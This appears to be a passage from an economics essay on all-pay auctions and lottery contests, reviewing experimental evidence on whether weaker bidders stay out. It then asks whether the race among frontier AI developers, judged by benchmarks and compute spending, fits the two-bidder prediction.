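Player 3's bid is 4.71 × (v/5)^17. The exponent is large because both rivals are usually stronger. A bid of b beats both of them with probability (b/4.71)^0.94, which is almost proportional to b. Each extra unit of bid therefore adds nearly the same chance of winning, so a small rise in player 3's valuation can raise its bid from tiny to large.

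Several numbers match those from the lottery contest with known valuations of 10, 8 and 5. The highest bid, 4.71, equals total effort in that lottery, and the three players again win 53, 41 and 6 percent of the time. The threshold for taking part is also the same, so player 3 would never bid if its valuation could be no higher than 4.44. The match is a coincidence of the algebra and depends on every valuation in a player's range being equally likely.

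Suppose player 3's valuation can be anything from 0 to 4. Players 1 and 2 bid up to 4.44, and a bid of b beats both of them with probability b/4.44. Even if player 3 values the prize at 4, it gets back on average only 90 cents for each dollar it bids, so it stays out. In a fifth of such cases it values the prize more than either rival does, but it cannot tell which cases those are.

Parreiras and Rubinchik (2010), in *Contests with three or more heterogeneous agents*, show that this kind of exclusion can arise more generally when bidders differ in how their valuations are distributed and in their attitudes to risk. A bidder may stay out whatever its valuation, or its effort may jump from zero to a large amount as its valuation rises. Neither happens with two bidders, or with any number of identical ones, in the kind of equilibrium they study, where effort never falls as the valuation rises.

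A policy meant to help weak contestants can push one of them out. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Preferential Treatment may Hurt*, considers a strong, a weak and a very weak contestant, each with a private valuation of the prize. The very weak one reaches low scores more easily than the weak one but finds high scores harder to reach. If the organizer handicaps the strong contestant to help the other two, the weak contestant may compete harder because it now has a better chance against the strong one. For some cost curves, this drives the very weak contestant out whatever its valuation, even though it would sometimes have competed without the policy. Kirkegaard shows that preferential treatment never hurts the weaker contestants when everyone knows the valuations.

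### Private information by itself decides little

Siegel (2012), in *Participation in deterministic contests*, showed that in a contest for m identical prizes, private information is neither necessary nor sufficient for more than m + 1 players to take part. Economists had tended to associate exactly m + 1 active players with complete information, and more than m + 1 with private information.

It is not necessary because a third firm can compete for a single prize under complete information if costs cross. To see why it is not sufficient, suppose all three players have private valuations, but player 1's is always between 9.9 and 10.1, player 2's between 7.9 and 8.1, and player 3's between 4.9 and 5.1. Nobody knows a rival's exact valuation, but everybody knows the order. The proof for complete information then needs only small changes:

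- Player 1 can always outbid the others by going just above 8.1, so it gains at least 1.8, whatever its valuation. As before, its smallest bids can bring that much only if each rival sometimes bids zero.
- When player 2 bids zero, it gains nothing. It cannot gain more with a lower valuation than with a higher one, so it gains nothing when its valuation is 7.9.
- If player 3 ever bid, player 2 could copy player 3's highest bid when its own valuation was 7.9. It would win at least as often and value the prize more, so it would make a profit. Since it cannot, player 3 never bids.

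The last step fails if player 3's valuation can be higher than player 2's, because copying player 3's highest bid may then lose money for player 2. Uncertainty about whose valuation is higher can therefore lead a third player to bid, as it does when the valuations range up to 10, 8 and 5. But if player 3's range stops at 4, player 3 never bids, even though the range still overlaps with the other two.

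## Laboratory tests of whether weaker bidders stay out

Few experiments directly test whether the weakest of three unequal bidders stays out. Most laboratory all-pay auctions with known valuations use equal bidders, and some of the others have only two bidders. *Exclusion in the all-pay auction* (Fehr and Schmid, 2017) comes closest. It tests whether an organizer gains by barring the strongest bidder, which required three unequal bidders whose valuations everyone knew.

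### Three unequal bidders

The subjects were 144 students in Berlin, who each played 50 rounds. The prize was worth 16 points to player 2 and 15 to player 3. It was worth 30 points to player 1 in some sessions and 51 in others. The computer drew new groups and roles for every round, so the same person was sometimes the strongest bidder and sometimes the weakest. In about half the rounds, chosen at random, the computer barred player 1 from bidding, and the others knew this before they bid. The table covers the roughly 1,200 auctions in which all three could bid.

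| | Zero bids, predicted | Zero bids, observed | Average bid, predicted | Average bid, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 (30) | 0% | 0% | 8 | 13.7 |
| Player 2 (16) | 47% | 72% | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Player 3 (15) | 100% | 76% | 0 | 1.7 |
| Player 1 (51) | 0% | 0.4% | 8 | 15.1 |
| Player 2 (16) | 69% | 68% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Player 3 (15) | 100% | 78% | 0 | 1.1 |

Player 3 should never have bid, but it did in almost a quarter of auctions. Still, the prediction that at most two players will bid held in 92 percent of auctions. In about 15 percent of all auctions, player 2 stayed out and player 3 bid against player 1 instead.

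When the computer barred player 1, player 3's average bid rose from 1.7 to 6.5 in the sessions where player 1's valuation was 30, and from 1.1 to 5.5 in the others. The theory predicts a rise from 0 to 7. The people in the role of player 3 and their valuation of 15 were the same with and without player 1, so the presence of a much stronger rival must have lowered their bids.

The theory does worse on the difference between players 2 and 3. When player 1's valuation was 30, it predicted that player 2 would bid in 53 percent of auctions and player 3 in none. Player 2 bid in 28 percent and player 3 in 24 percent.

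Perhaps the students treated values of 16 and 15 as equal. If the prize were worth 16 to both weaker players and 30 to player 1, there would be an equilibrium in which each weaker player bids zero 68 percent of the time and 2.4 on average. This is much closer to how the students bid. If the prize were worth 51 to player 1, the same calculation would give 83 percent and 1.3, which fits their bids less well.

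Fehr and Schmid also ran sessions with another 72 students in which the valuations changed every round. In one version the two weaker valuations averaged 17.9 and 13, a gap that is hard to overlook, and the weakest player still bid 2.2 on average. Across both versions it bid in 29 percent of auctions. So near-ties can't be the whole explanation, although the changing valuations also made the game harder to work out. (In the other version, a programming mistake gave the two weaker players exactly the same valuation a fifth of the time, when the theory does allow a third bidder. Leaving those rounds out made little difference.)

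### The strongest bidder spends too much

Player 1 departed most from the theory, which predicts that it will spread its bids evenly from 0 to 16. Instead, it bid 16 or more in 63 percent of auctions when its valuation was 30, and in 74 percent when its valuation was 51. Fehr and Schmid call this the safe strategy, because a bid just above 16 beats any rival who refuses to lose money.

Safe bids were still outbid in about 6 percent of cases, because the weaker players occasionally bid more than the prize was worth to them. Safe bids also earned player 1 less on average than lower bids did. With a valuation of 30, player 1 gained an average of 11.0 from safe bids and 14.9 from lower ones. With a valuation of 51, the averages were 30.4 and 35.9.

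Player 2's frequent absence looks sensible given how player 1 bid. When its valuation was 30, player 1 bid less than 16 only 37.5 percent of the time, and it spread those bids fairly evenly. A bid below 16 from player 2 would therefore have returned at most about 38 cents on the dollar, even with player 3 absent. Player 2 should have stayed out altogether, and so should player 3, whose actual bids returned about 42 cents on the dollar.

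This overspending also reversed the predicted effect of barring the strongest bidder. With valuations of 51, 16 and 15, barring player 1 was predicted to raise the average total bid from 10.5 to 14.5. The actual total was 14.5 without player 1 but 18.3 with player 1. When Fehr and Schmid replaced player 1's actual bids with the predicted ones and kept everyone else's, barring player 1 did raise the total.

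Practice brought player 1 slightly closer to the prediction. The chance of a safe bid fell by roughly 0.3 percentage points per round, or about 15 points over the whole experiment. The sessions with changing valuations showed no such trend. Players who had just seen a high winning bid were more likely to bid safely the next time, so safe bidding partly sustained itself.

### Two unequal bidders

With only two bidders, the theory predicts the weaker one's behaviour well. In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022) ran five versions of a two-player auction with 240 students in Bonn. The prize was worth 180 to one player and 60 to the other. Each student played 20 rounds in one role and then 20 in the other.

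In the basic version, which 48 of the students played, the cap on bids was too high to matter. Theory predicts that the weaker player will bid nothing two-thirds of the time and average 10 overall. Weaker players averaged 11.7, and the distribution of their bids, including the zeros, was very close to the prediction. Stronger players averaged 35.2 rather than the predicted 30, partly because they bid about 60, the safe amount in this version, more often than predicted.

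The stronger player's average fell toward the prediction, from about 37 in the first ten rounds of each role to 33.3 in the last ten. The weaker player's average rose from about 11 to 12.4, slightly away from the prediction.

The students did not randomize in the way the theory requires. Students who bid high in one round tended to bid high in the next, and stronger players also bid more after their rival had bid high. The overall frequencies of bids can therefore roughly match the theory even if no individual bids at random.

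The stronger player also bid very low more often than it should have. The weaker player earned 5.1 on average from a bid of 2.2, which means it won about 12 percent of the time instead of the predicted 4 percent. A third player with a valuation of 50 might have profited from this. If the other two kept bidding as they did, a bid of 2.2 would beat both of them about 8 percent of the time and gain roughly 2 on average. In the Berlin experiment, player 1 almost never bid zero and usually bid 16 or more, so a third player would not have had this opportunity.

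Weaker players can also give up too easily. In another version, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues capped bids at 29 and settled ties by coin toss. Both players should then bid 29 every time. The weaker player did so in 68 percent of cases but bid nothing in 22 percent, even though a bid of 29 would have earned it 6.2 on average.

### Crossing costs, private ability and lotteries

Riyanto, Yang and Zhu, in *All-pay contests with unordered cost asymmetry*, tested Siegel's contests in which players' cost curves cross. Bids and payoffs largely followed the theory, but the weakest contestants took part too often. Some participation by these players is consistent with the theory, because a third player can enter when low scores cost that player little. The excess participation is harder to explain, but the low scores attracted these players.

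By contrast, when ability is private, weaker players stay out more than theory predicts. Effort should rise smoothly with ability, and even a fairly weak player should make a small effort. In *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, Müller and Schotter (2010) found that subjects instead split into two groups. Those with low ability made little or no effort, and those with high ability made more than predicted. Average effort was still consistent with the theory, so the averages alone would not have revealed the dropouts.

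Lotteries give weaker players more reason to compete, and some evidence suggests that people respond to this. Fehr and Schmid cite a 2010 experiment by Cason, Masters and Sheremeta in which people chose whether to enter a contest. A contest that gave the whole prize to the best performer attracted mainly people of high ability. When contestants shared the prize in proportion to performance, which gives the same average return as a lottery, people of low ability also entered.

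Davis and Reilly (1998), in *Do too many cooks always spoil the stew?*, compared all-pay auctions with lotteries. They included a buyer who spends money to defend itself against the rent seekers, much like the consumer group in Baye and colleagues' monopoly example. As predicted, the auctions used up more of the prize than the lotteries, and the buyer's presence reduced the waste. But players consistently spent more than predicted. Because the comparison is of total costs, it provides little evidence on whether a player below the lottery's participation threshold really spends nothing.

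Even in a lottery, weaker players may hold back more than theory predicts. March and Sahm (2017), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested a two-player contest in which theory predicts that both players spend the same amount, however unequal their abilities. For a prize of 100, the prediction is 25 each if they are equally able and 18.75 each if one is three times as able as the other. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, cite this experiment among several in which inequality discouraged the weaker player more than the stronger one. Field data also show that good professional golfers play worse when Tiger Woods is in the tournament.

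### Why the third player bids

Overspending is common in contest experiments, and Chowdhury and colleagues list many proposed causes, including mistakes and the enjoyment of winning. In all-pay auctions, overspending appears reliably with more than two players but not always with two. However, several of the usual explanations for high spending do not explain why a third player bids at all.

A dislike of losses should keep player 3 out, since most of its bids lose, so it does not explain why player 3 bids. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues show that it also fails to explain why players give up too easily. However much two players dislike losses, they cannot both bid zero some of the time in equilibrium, because either could then win those auctions with a tiny bid. Yet in two of the versions with a cap on bids, both players bid zero a substantial part of the time.

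Regret may explain the safe strategy. If player 1 bids low and loses, it gives up a sure profit of about 14 when its valuation is 30 and about 35 when its valuation is 51, and it did bid safely more often at the higher valuation. But player 3 has no sure profit to give up, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

Limited reasoning is another possible explanation. Suppose the least sophisticated players bid at random up to their own valuation, and the others reason one or more steps beyond that. A player 1 who expects random bids will bid safely. A player 3 who reasons even one step ahead will stay out, so under this explanation all of player 3's bids come from people who bid at random.

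The enjoyment of winning seems a more promising explanation, because some bids make no sense without it. When player 1's valuation was 30, about 12 percent of player 3's positive bids were 15 or more. Player 3's valuation was only 15, so those bids could not make a profit even if they won. But if all players enjoy winning equally, player 3 should still stay out. For example, adding 3 points to each valuation turns 30, 16 and 15 into 33, 19 and 18, which still leaves player 3 with the lowest.

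Enjoyment of winning can lead player 3 to bid only if people differ in how much they enjoy it. Where the gap between players 2 and 3 was a single point, worth ten cents, a small difference in how much two students liked winning could reverse their order. Neither would know how much the other liked winning, so the auction would become one with private valuations, and a third player may well bid in such an auction. This explanation is weaker for the sessions in which the gap averaged about five points.

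Experimenters have tried to measure the enjoyment of winning by offering a prize worth nothing. People who bid for it tend to overbid for real prizes too, but they may just be making mistakes in both cases.

Practice should reduce mistakes but not change tastes. According to Fehr and Schmid, the weaker players did not bid less with practice, which seems to favour tastes as the explanation for their bidding. But the students had little reason to correct a mistake. Playing the third bidder badly cost an average of about 1 point (ten cents) per round, and only 10 of the 50 rounds counted for payment, so the expected cost was about two cents per round.

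## Whether the AI race meets the conditions

The two-bidder theorem would apply to the AI race if all of the following were true:

- There is one prize, which the contestants cannot share.
- The largest effort is almost certain to win it.
- Losers cannot recover what they spent.
- The contestants differ in strength, with no tie for second place.
- A contestant that is more efficient than another at one level of effort is more efficient at every level.
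- Everyone knows the ranking.
- The contestants commit themselves once, all at the same moment.

A contestant's strength here is its valuation, which is what winning is worth to it divided by its cost per unit of progress. Only the two strongest developers compete if every condition holds, but a third might also compete if one fails.

Several developers could be the third bidder in the AI race. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, and China has several more developers. A race between countries would have to meet the same conditions, but most of the evidence is about companies.

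### Models that fix the number in advance

Most models of the AI race fix the number of competitors in advance, though a formal model could instead start with many unequal developers and work out how many compete.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. A team's score is its capability minus the care it takes over safety, and the highest score wins for certain. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger depends only on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The strongest team can then maintain a safety level of only 0.3, its lead over the second team, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Removing the third team would not change that risk.

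This resembles the two-bidder result but has a different cause. In this model a team bids by giving up safety, and only the winner runs the risk, because the losers never build their AI. A losing bid therefore carries no penalty, as in an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays and the second-strongest bidder sets the price. Extra teams raise the danger on average, because the best two of many are likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

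Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to this model, so the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. The original model is a limiting case of theirs, just as the all-pay auction is a limiting case of the Tullock contest. But they assume two states from the start. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also has two sides, a leader and a laggard. It shows that the laggard does not use the risky technology until it has caught up if it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. This result explains how two contestants might be reduced to one, but it does not explain why a third would not compete.

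More recent models also assume the number of competitors. *Racing to Ruin* has two firms that advance at the same speed, although Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on how far the race goes also holds for more than two firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two equal players, consistent with a race between the United States and China, but acknowledges that the real race may have more. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) allows two or more players, all with the same sunk cost.

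In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), companies repeatedly choose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. The race ends at random after at least five rounds, and the company furthest ahead takes the prize or shares it with any tied with it. Being ahead determines who wins as fully as the highest bid does in an all-pay auction, but no company can stay out of the race.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, take the number of firms as given and study the effect of changing it. They find that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety.

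None of these models shows that only two developers would compete out of a larger, unequal group. Several assume equal players, and in an all-pay auction among equals, any number from two to all of them may compete. The case for two contestants therefore has to rest on whether the AI race meets the conditions.

### One prize or several

A single prize is most plausible if AI can speed up the development of better AI. A small lead could then grow until nobody could catch up, so the winner of this contest would also win all the later ones. Anthropic reports in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

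*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* illustrates how much a short lead might matter. In its scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and half of that progress comes in the last three months. A lab three months behind would have made only half the progress when the leader finished. These numbers are assumptions, and measurements are hard to obtain.

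The testing organization METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Today's market does not look like a single prize. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers in use, a measure that gives more weight to those with more traffic, rose 2.7-fold. Models within 150 points of the leader on LM Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, handled 70 percent of the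 traffic. By the usual formula for such ratings, a model 150 points behind wins about 30 percent of comparisons with the leader. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, but its customers evidently do not all insist on the best model.

Income for the runners-up is not enough by itself to bring in a third contestant, because a company that would earn the same in second place as in tenth has no reason to spend money on coming second. Such income keeps more companies in the race only if they must stay close to the leader to earn it, and the OpenRouter figures suggest that they must. The income is then something like a second prize, and an all-pay auction with two equal prizes generally has three active players.

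The AI race may also be several contests. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked models on nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Six models from five companies each led at least one test: two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Moonshot. If customers choose a different supplier for each kind of work, the theorem could hold for each kind while more than two companies stay in business. Some of these strengths also last. Raman and colleagues divided 13 developers' results into eight categories and found that in 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did better or worse in every quarter than its overall standing predicted.

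Models further behind handled the other 30 percent of the OpenRouter traffic. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may earn their developers little, but they can make first place less valuable by taking customers from the leader.

The argument for a single prize is therefore about the future. If developers expect self-improving AI to give one of them a permanent lead, they may already be competing for that lead. But this prospect also brings a shared danger, because in several of the models above, one developer's haste lowers the chance that any of them will enjoy the prize. When one player's effort changes the prize's value to the others, an equilibrium with only two active players can still exist, but there may be others.

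### Whether the largest effort wins

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that luck matters less when a new technology refines an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra spending might have achieved nothing. By 1942 the range had narrowed greatly, and the United States could forecast how long the work would take.

Training AI models is partly predictable in this way. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that developers can forecast a model's strength from its pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, taken before the later stages of training. If effort produces predictable results and customers recognize the best model, the developer that puts in the most effort should usually win.

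First place has changed hands, however. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the research group Epoch AI's index with a score of about 154 (Epoch AI, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*). After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On a different set of tests, Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

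A change of leader is not by itself evidence of luck. In an all-pay auction between players with valuations of 10 and 8, the weaker player wins 40 percent of the time because both choose their bids at random. A lead that passed only between OpenAI and Anthropic would fit the theory well. A third winner fits only if the ranking by strength changed in the meantime, because the third-strongest player never bids.

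If luck does matter, a Tullock contest describes the race better, and a third player can compete if it is strong enough. A little luck would not make room for a third player, because two leaders can keep out everyone weaker even when the contest is only modestly more decisive than a lottery.

Nobody has measured how much a lead improves a lab's chance of winning the AI race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a formula in which each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds by the same factor. In its main case, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning. The same factor gives a lab six months behind a single rival a 39 percent chance, so weaker labs can still win fairly often. But the factor was set to make the labs in the model put half their computing power into research, not estimated from past races.

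### Whether the losers' money is gone

Much of what a developer spends is unrecoverable, including salaries, electricity and the cost of training a model that nobody wants.

A developer can recover some of what it spends on chips, because it can use the same ones to train models, do safety research or serve customers, and can rent them out if it falls behind. That does not undermine the two-bidder result if every loser recovers the same share of its spending, but not all of it.

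Player 3 may have reason to bid if it can recover more of a losing bid than its rivals can. Take valuations of 10, 8 and 5 again, and suppose player 3 alone can recover 90 percent of a losing bid, perhaps because it has another business that needs the equipment. If the leaders bid as in the basic model, a bid of 3 wins about 19 percent of the time. Player 3 gains 2 if it wins and loses only 0.3 if it loses, so it makes about 0.13 on average. Without the recovery, it would lose about 2.1 on average. Staying out is therefore no longer an equilibrium strategy for player 3 when the leaders bid this way, even though it still values the prize least.

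A large technology company with many other uses for its data centres might be in this position, but a firm that only develops AI would not. So this condition is doubtful for the companies most likely to be third.

### Who is second?

In late October 2026, the AI race looked like a contest between two companies. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in Artificial Analysis' ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57, while Google's best model scored 50.

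Three weeks later, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, five points more than GPT-6 Astra and two more than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Claude Fable 5.2 ranked higher. Gemini 4 Carbon had outscored every OpenAI model until GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so second place among the companies had passed from OpenAI to Google and back within those three weeks.

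The field has also become more crowded over a longer period. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models on LM Arena shrank by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

Close scores alone do not give a third bidder a reason to compete, because the theory requires an exact tie. But when the gaps are this small, a company may not know whether it is second or third. Epoch AI gives a range of about 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154. If later scores are about as uncertain, the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 is weak evidence of which was better.

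The measured gap between developers also depends on which tests are used. Artificial Analysis found that the best model from the open-weight developers was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of its index and 12 points behind on the new one.

A more basic problem with inferring contestants' strength from these rankings is that a company's test score depends on how much it chose to spend as well as on its valuation. In the all-pay auction, player 2 sometimes bids nothing, and when that happens an observer who ranked the players by results could not tell player 2 from player 3. Similarly, a company with a modest model may be a weak contestant, or a strong one that has not yet made its main effort.

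### Catching up and getting ahead

A developer with better researchers, tools and models might do everything more cheaply than its rivals. The ranking of costs would then be the same at every level, as the two-bidder result requires.

Computing power is only part of those costs. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that were the most capable anywhere when they were released. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

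A developer's spending on chips is only part of its bid, so ranking developers by chip budget may put them in the wrong order of strength. A developer that finds a better method lowers its cost per unit of progress, which raises its valuation in the sense used here. If the method stays secret, the ranking can change without outsiders noticing. If it leaks or the developer publishes it, rivals benefit without paying for the research.

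Cheap imitation can make firms' cost curves cross, which is what lets a third firm compete in Siegel's example. A developer that builds on published methods and downloadable models might get close to the leaders at low cost but lack the original research it would need to overtake them.

There is some evidence that catching up is easier than leading. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's new models with the best rival model in each category. For every 10 points a developer had been behind, its next release improved by 4.8 points more, and measurement error alone does not seem to explain the pattern. But this does not show that costs cross, because catching up may be equally cheap for everyone who is behind. In that case, the strongest developers would still be the most efficient at every level. Testing the condition would require data on what different companies pay for the same improvement,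 which they do not publish.

### What rivals know

Developers know a lot about one another. They can test each other's released models and read their papers, and some now publish internal measurements. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded by releasing Anthropic's.

These curves leave out reinforcement learning, an important later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on it. Rivals could also have learned how strong Anthropic was from the evidence it removed from METR's assessment.

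Independent tests give different answers about which model is ahead. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks, though it rated the model poor at software engineering. The tests are more consistent about which two models are at the top. Epoch AI's index also had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the first two places, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The two-bidder result depends less on which of the leaders is first than on whether every other competitor knows that it is weaker than both.

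Rivals in a race can be badly wrong about who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that in the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Secrecy about exact strength would bring in a third contestant only if that contestant had a real chance of being stronger than the second. Google could reasonably have believed it had such a chance in November 2026, but a developer whose best model scored 26 points below the leader's had much less reason to believe so.

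### One sealed bid, or many visible ones

Some decisions about AI resemble sealed bids. A developer has to order chips and plan data centres long before it can see what its rivals will release. For a single generation of models, each company may in effect choose its effort without knowing the others' choices.

But the race has many generations, and companies can raise their bids, slow down or stop after seeing what others have done. Fudenberg and Koh model such a race, in which firms watch each other continuously and each decides when to stop for good.

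Who competes depends on what rivals can observe. Suppose players with valuations of 10, 8 and 5 bid in turn and in public. If player 1 goes first, it can bid a cent more than 8, which nobody can profitably beat, and gain almost 2. If it goes last, the others expect it to outbid them, so they bid nothing and player 1 wins with a cent. Either way, only one player competes instead of two. The example allows each player only one bid, but AI developers can add to their earlier bids. Fudenberg and Koh note that in research races where firms respond to each other's progress, laggards may give up or leapfrog the leader.

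An agreement to slow down could instead bring weaker developers back into the race. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they are better able to understand and monitor what their models do. Such a limit corresponds to a cap on bids in the auction. If no player may bid more than 1.6, all three players bid exactly 1.6, and each wins a third of the time. Player 3 values the prize at 5, so its chance of winning is worth 1.67, slightly more than its bid. It can compete because the cap prevents the leaders from outbidding it.

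## Who is still spending in the AI race

If the AI race were an all-pay auction for one prize, and every developer knew which two were the strongest, no other developer would spend anything on it. Other kinds of contest leave room for more:

| Type of contest | Who spends |
|---|---|
| All-pay auction, one prize, known and unequal strengths | The two strongest |
| All-pay auction, m equal prizes | The m + 1 strongest |
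| All-pay auction, one prize, strengths private and close together | Anyone with a real chance of being stronger than the second |
| Lottery contest | Everyone above the participation threshold, with weaker players spending less |

Counting the spenders can rule out the two-bidder case, but it can't show which of the other cases applies, because nobody knows how many prizes there are or where the threshold is. Five spenders would fit either an all-pay auction with four prizes or a lottery contest.

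### What the big budgets pay for

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, calculated that Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, together planned to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other infrastructure. In the third quarter, all five except Microsoft invested more than their operations brought in. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that the combined spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta for the year grew from at least $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October.

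Much of the spending that suggests at least five bidders is not effort to win the prize, so it is not part of a bid. It buys capacity that the companies rent to others or use for something else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The table compares those estimates with the capital spending.

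| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Computing power its AI developer used, end of 2025 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | no estimate | |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | no estimate | |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |
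| OpenAI | not published | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Anthropic | $0.5 billion in the first half | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |

Amazon would rank first among the contestants by capital spending, and Anthropic last. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. Its models still led the rankings later that year. Anthropic rents nearly all its computing power, and the rent doesn't count as capital spending. The rent was $5.6 billion in the second quarter and nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

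Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but about half of Google's went to its cloud business, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shared the other half with services such as recommendations. Meta used roughly half of its own for choosing which posts and advertisements people see, at least until it turned harder towards frontier AI late that year. (Epoch AI knows little about the model-building efforts of Amazon and Microsoft, which may be large.)

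Even the computing power that developers use themselves overstates their bids. OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and serving customers. Revenue from customers can cover the cost of serving them, so only the research half is clearly an attempt to get ahead.

### Who bids when companies fund each other

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic. They also own part of the company, buy its products and compete with it, according to the prospectus for its share sale, cited in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

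In the model, the bidder is whoever chooses the effort, so Anthropic counts as its own bidder. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters and that a trust can elect most of the directors. Strategic business partners hold most of the company's non-voting shares.

Adding Microsoft's spending to OpenAI's can also count the same machines twice. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so Microsoft's budget for data centres overlaps with OpenAI's bill for using them. Some of Microsoft's machines also run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI has had no share of that revenue since April 2026, so it is hard to call those machines part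 of OpenAI's bid.

A company that owns part of a rival has less to gain from beating it. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and Google owns 10 percent of Anthropic. Google would get 10 if Anthropic won, so winning the prize instead would add only 90. Google would also lose the rent Anthropic pays it if it drove Anthropic out of the race. Both effects make winning worth less to Google, and in a close contest a small reduction could move a company from second to third in how much it values the prize.

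A supplier can also weaken a rival directly. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers may put their own needs first. That would raise Anthropic's cost per unit of progress and so lower its valuation. Anthropic is now leasing equipment for its own data centres, for about $125 billion over five years.

### Five contestants or two

With these corrections, at least five developers still spend heavily, and the fifth uses more than a third as much computing power as the first. If they are all after one prize, the two-bidder result doesn't describe their present spending.

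A lottery contest fits more easily. If computing power is a rough measure of effort, and each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the five developers' total, OpenAI would have a 28 percent chance, Google 26, Anthropic 19, Meta 16 and xAI 10. The formula for a player's share in a lottery contest then implies that xAI's valuation is about 80 percent of OpenAI's, and that a sixth developer would stay out if its valuation were below about 72 percent of OpenAI's.

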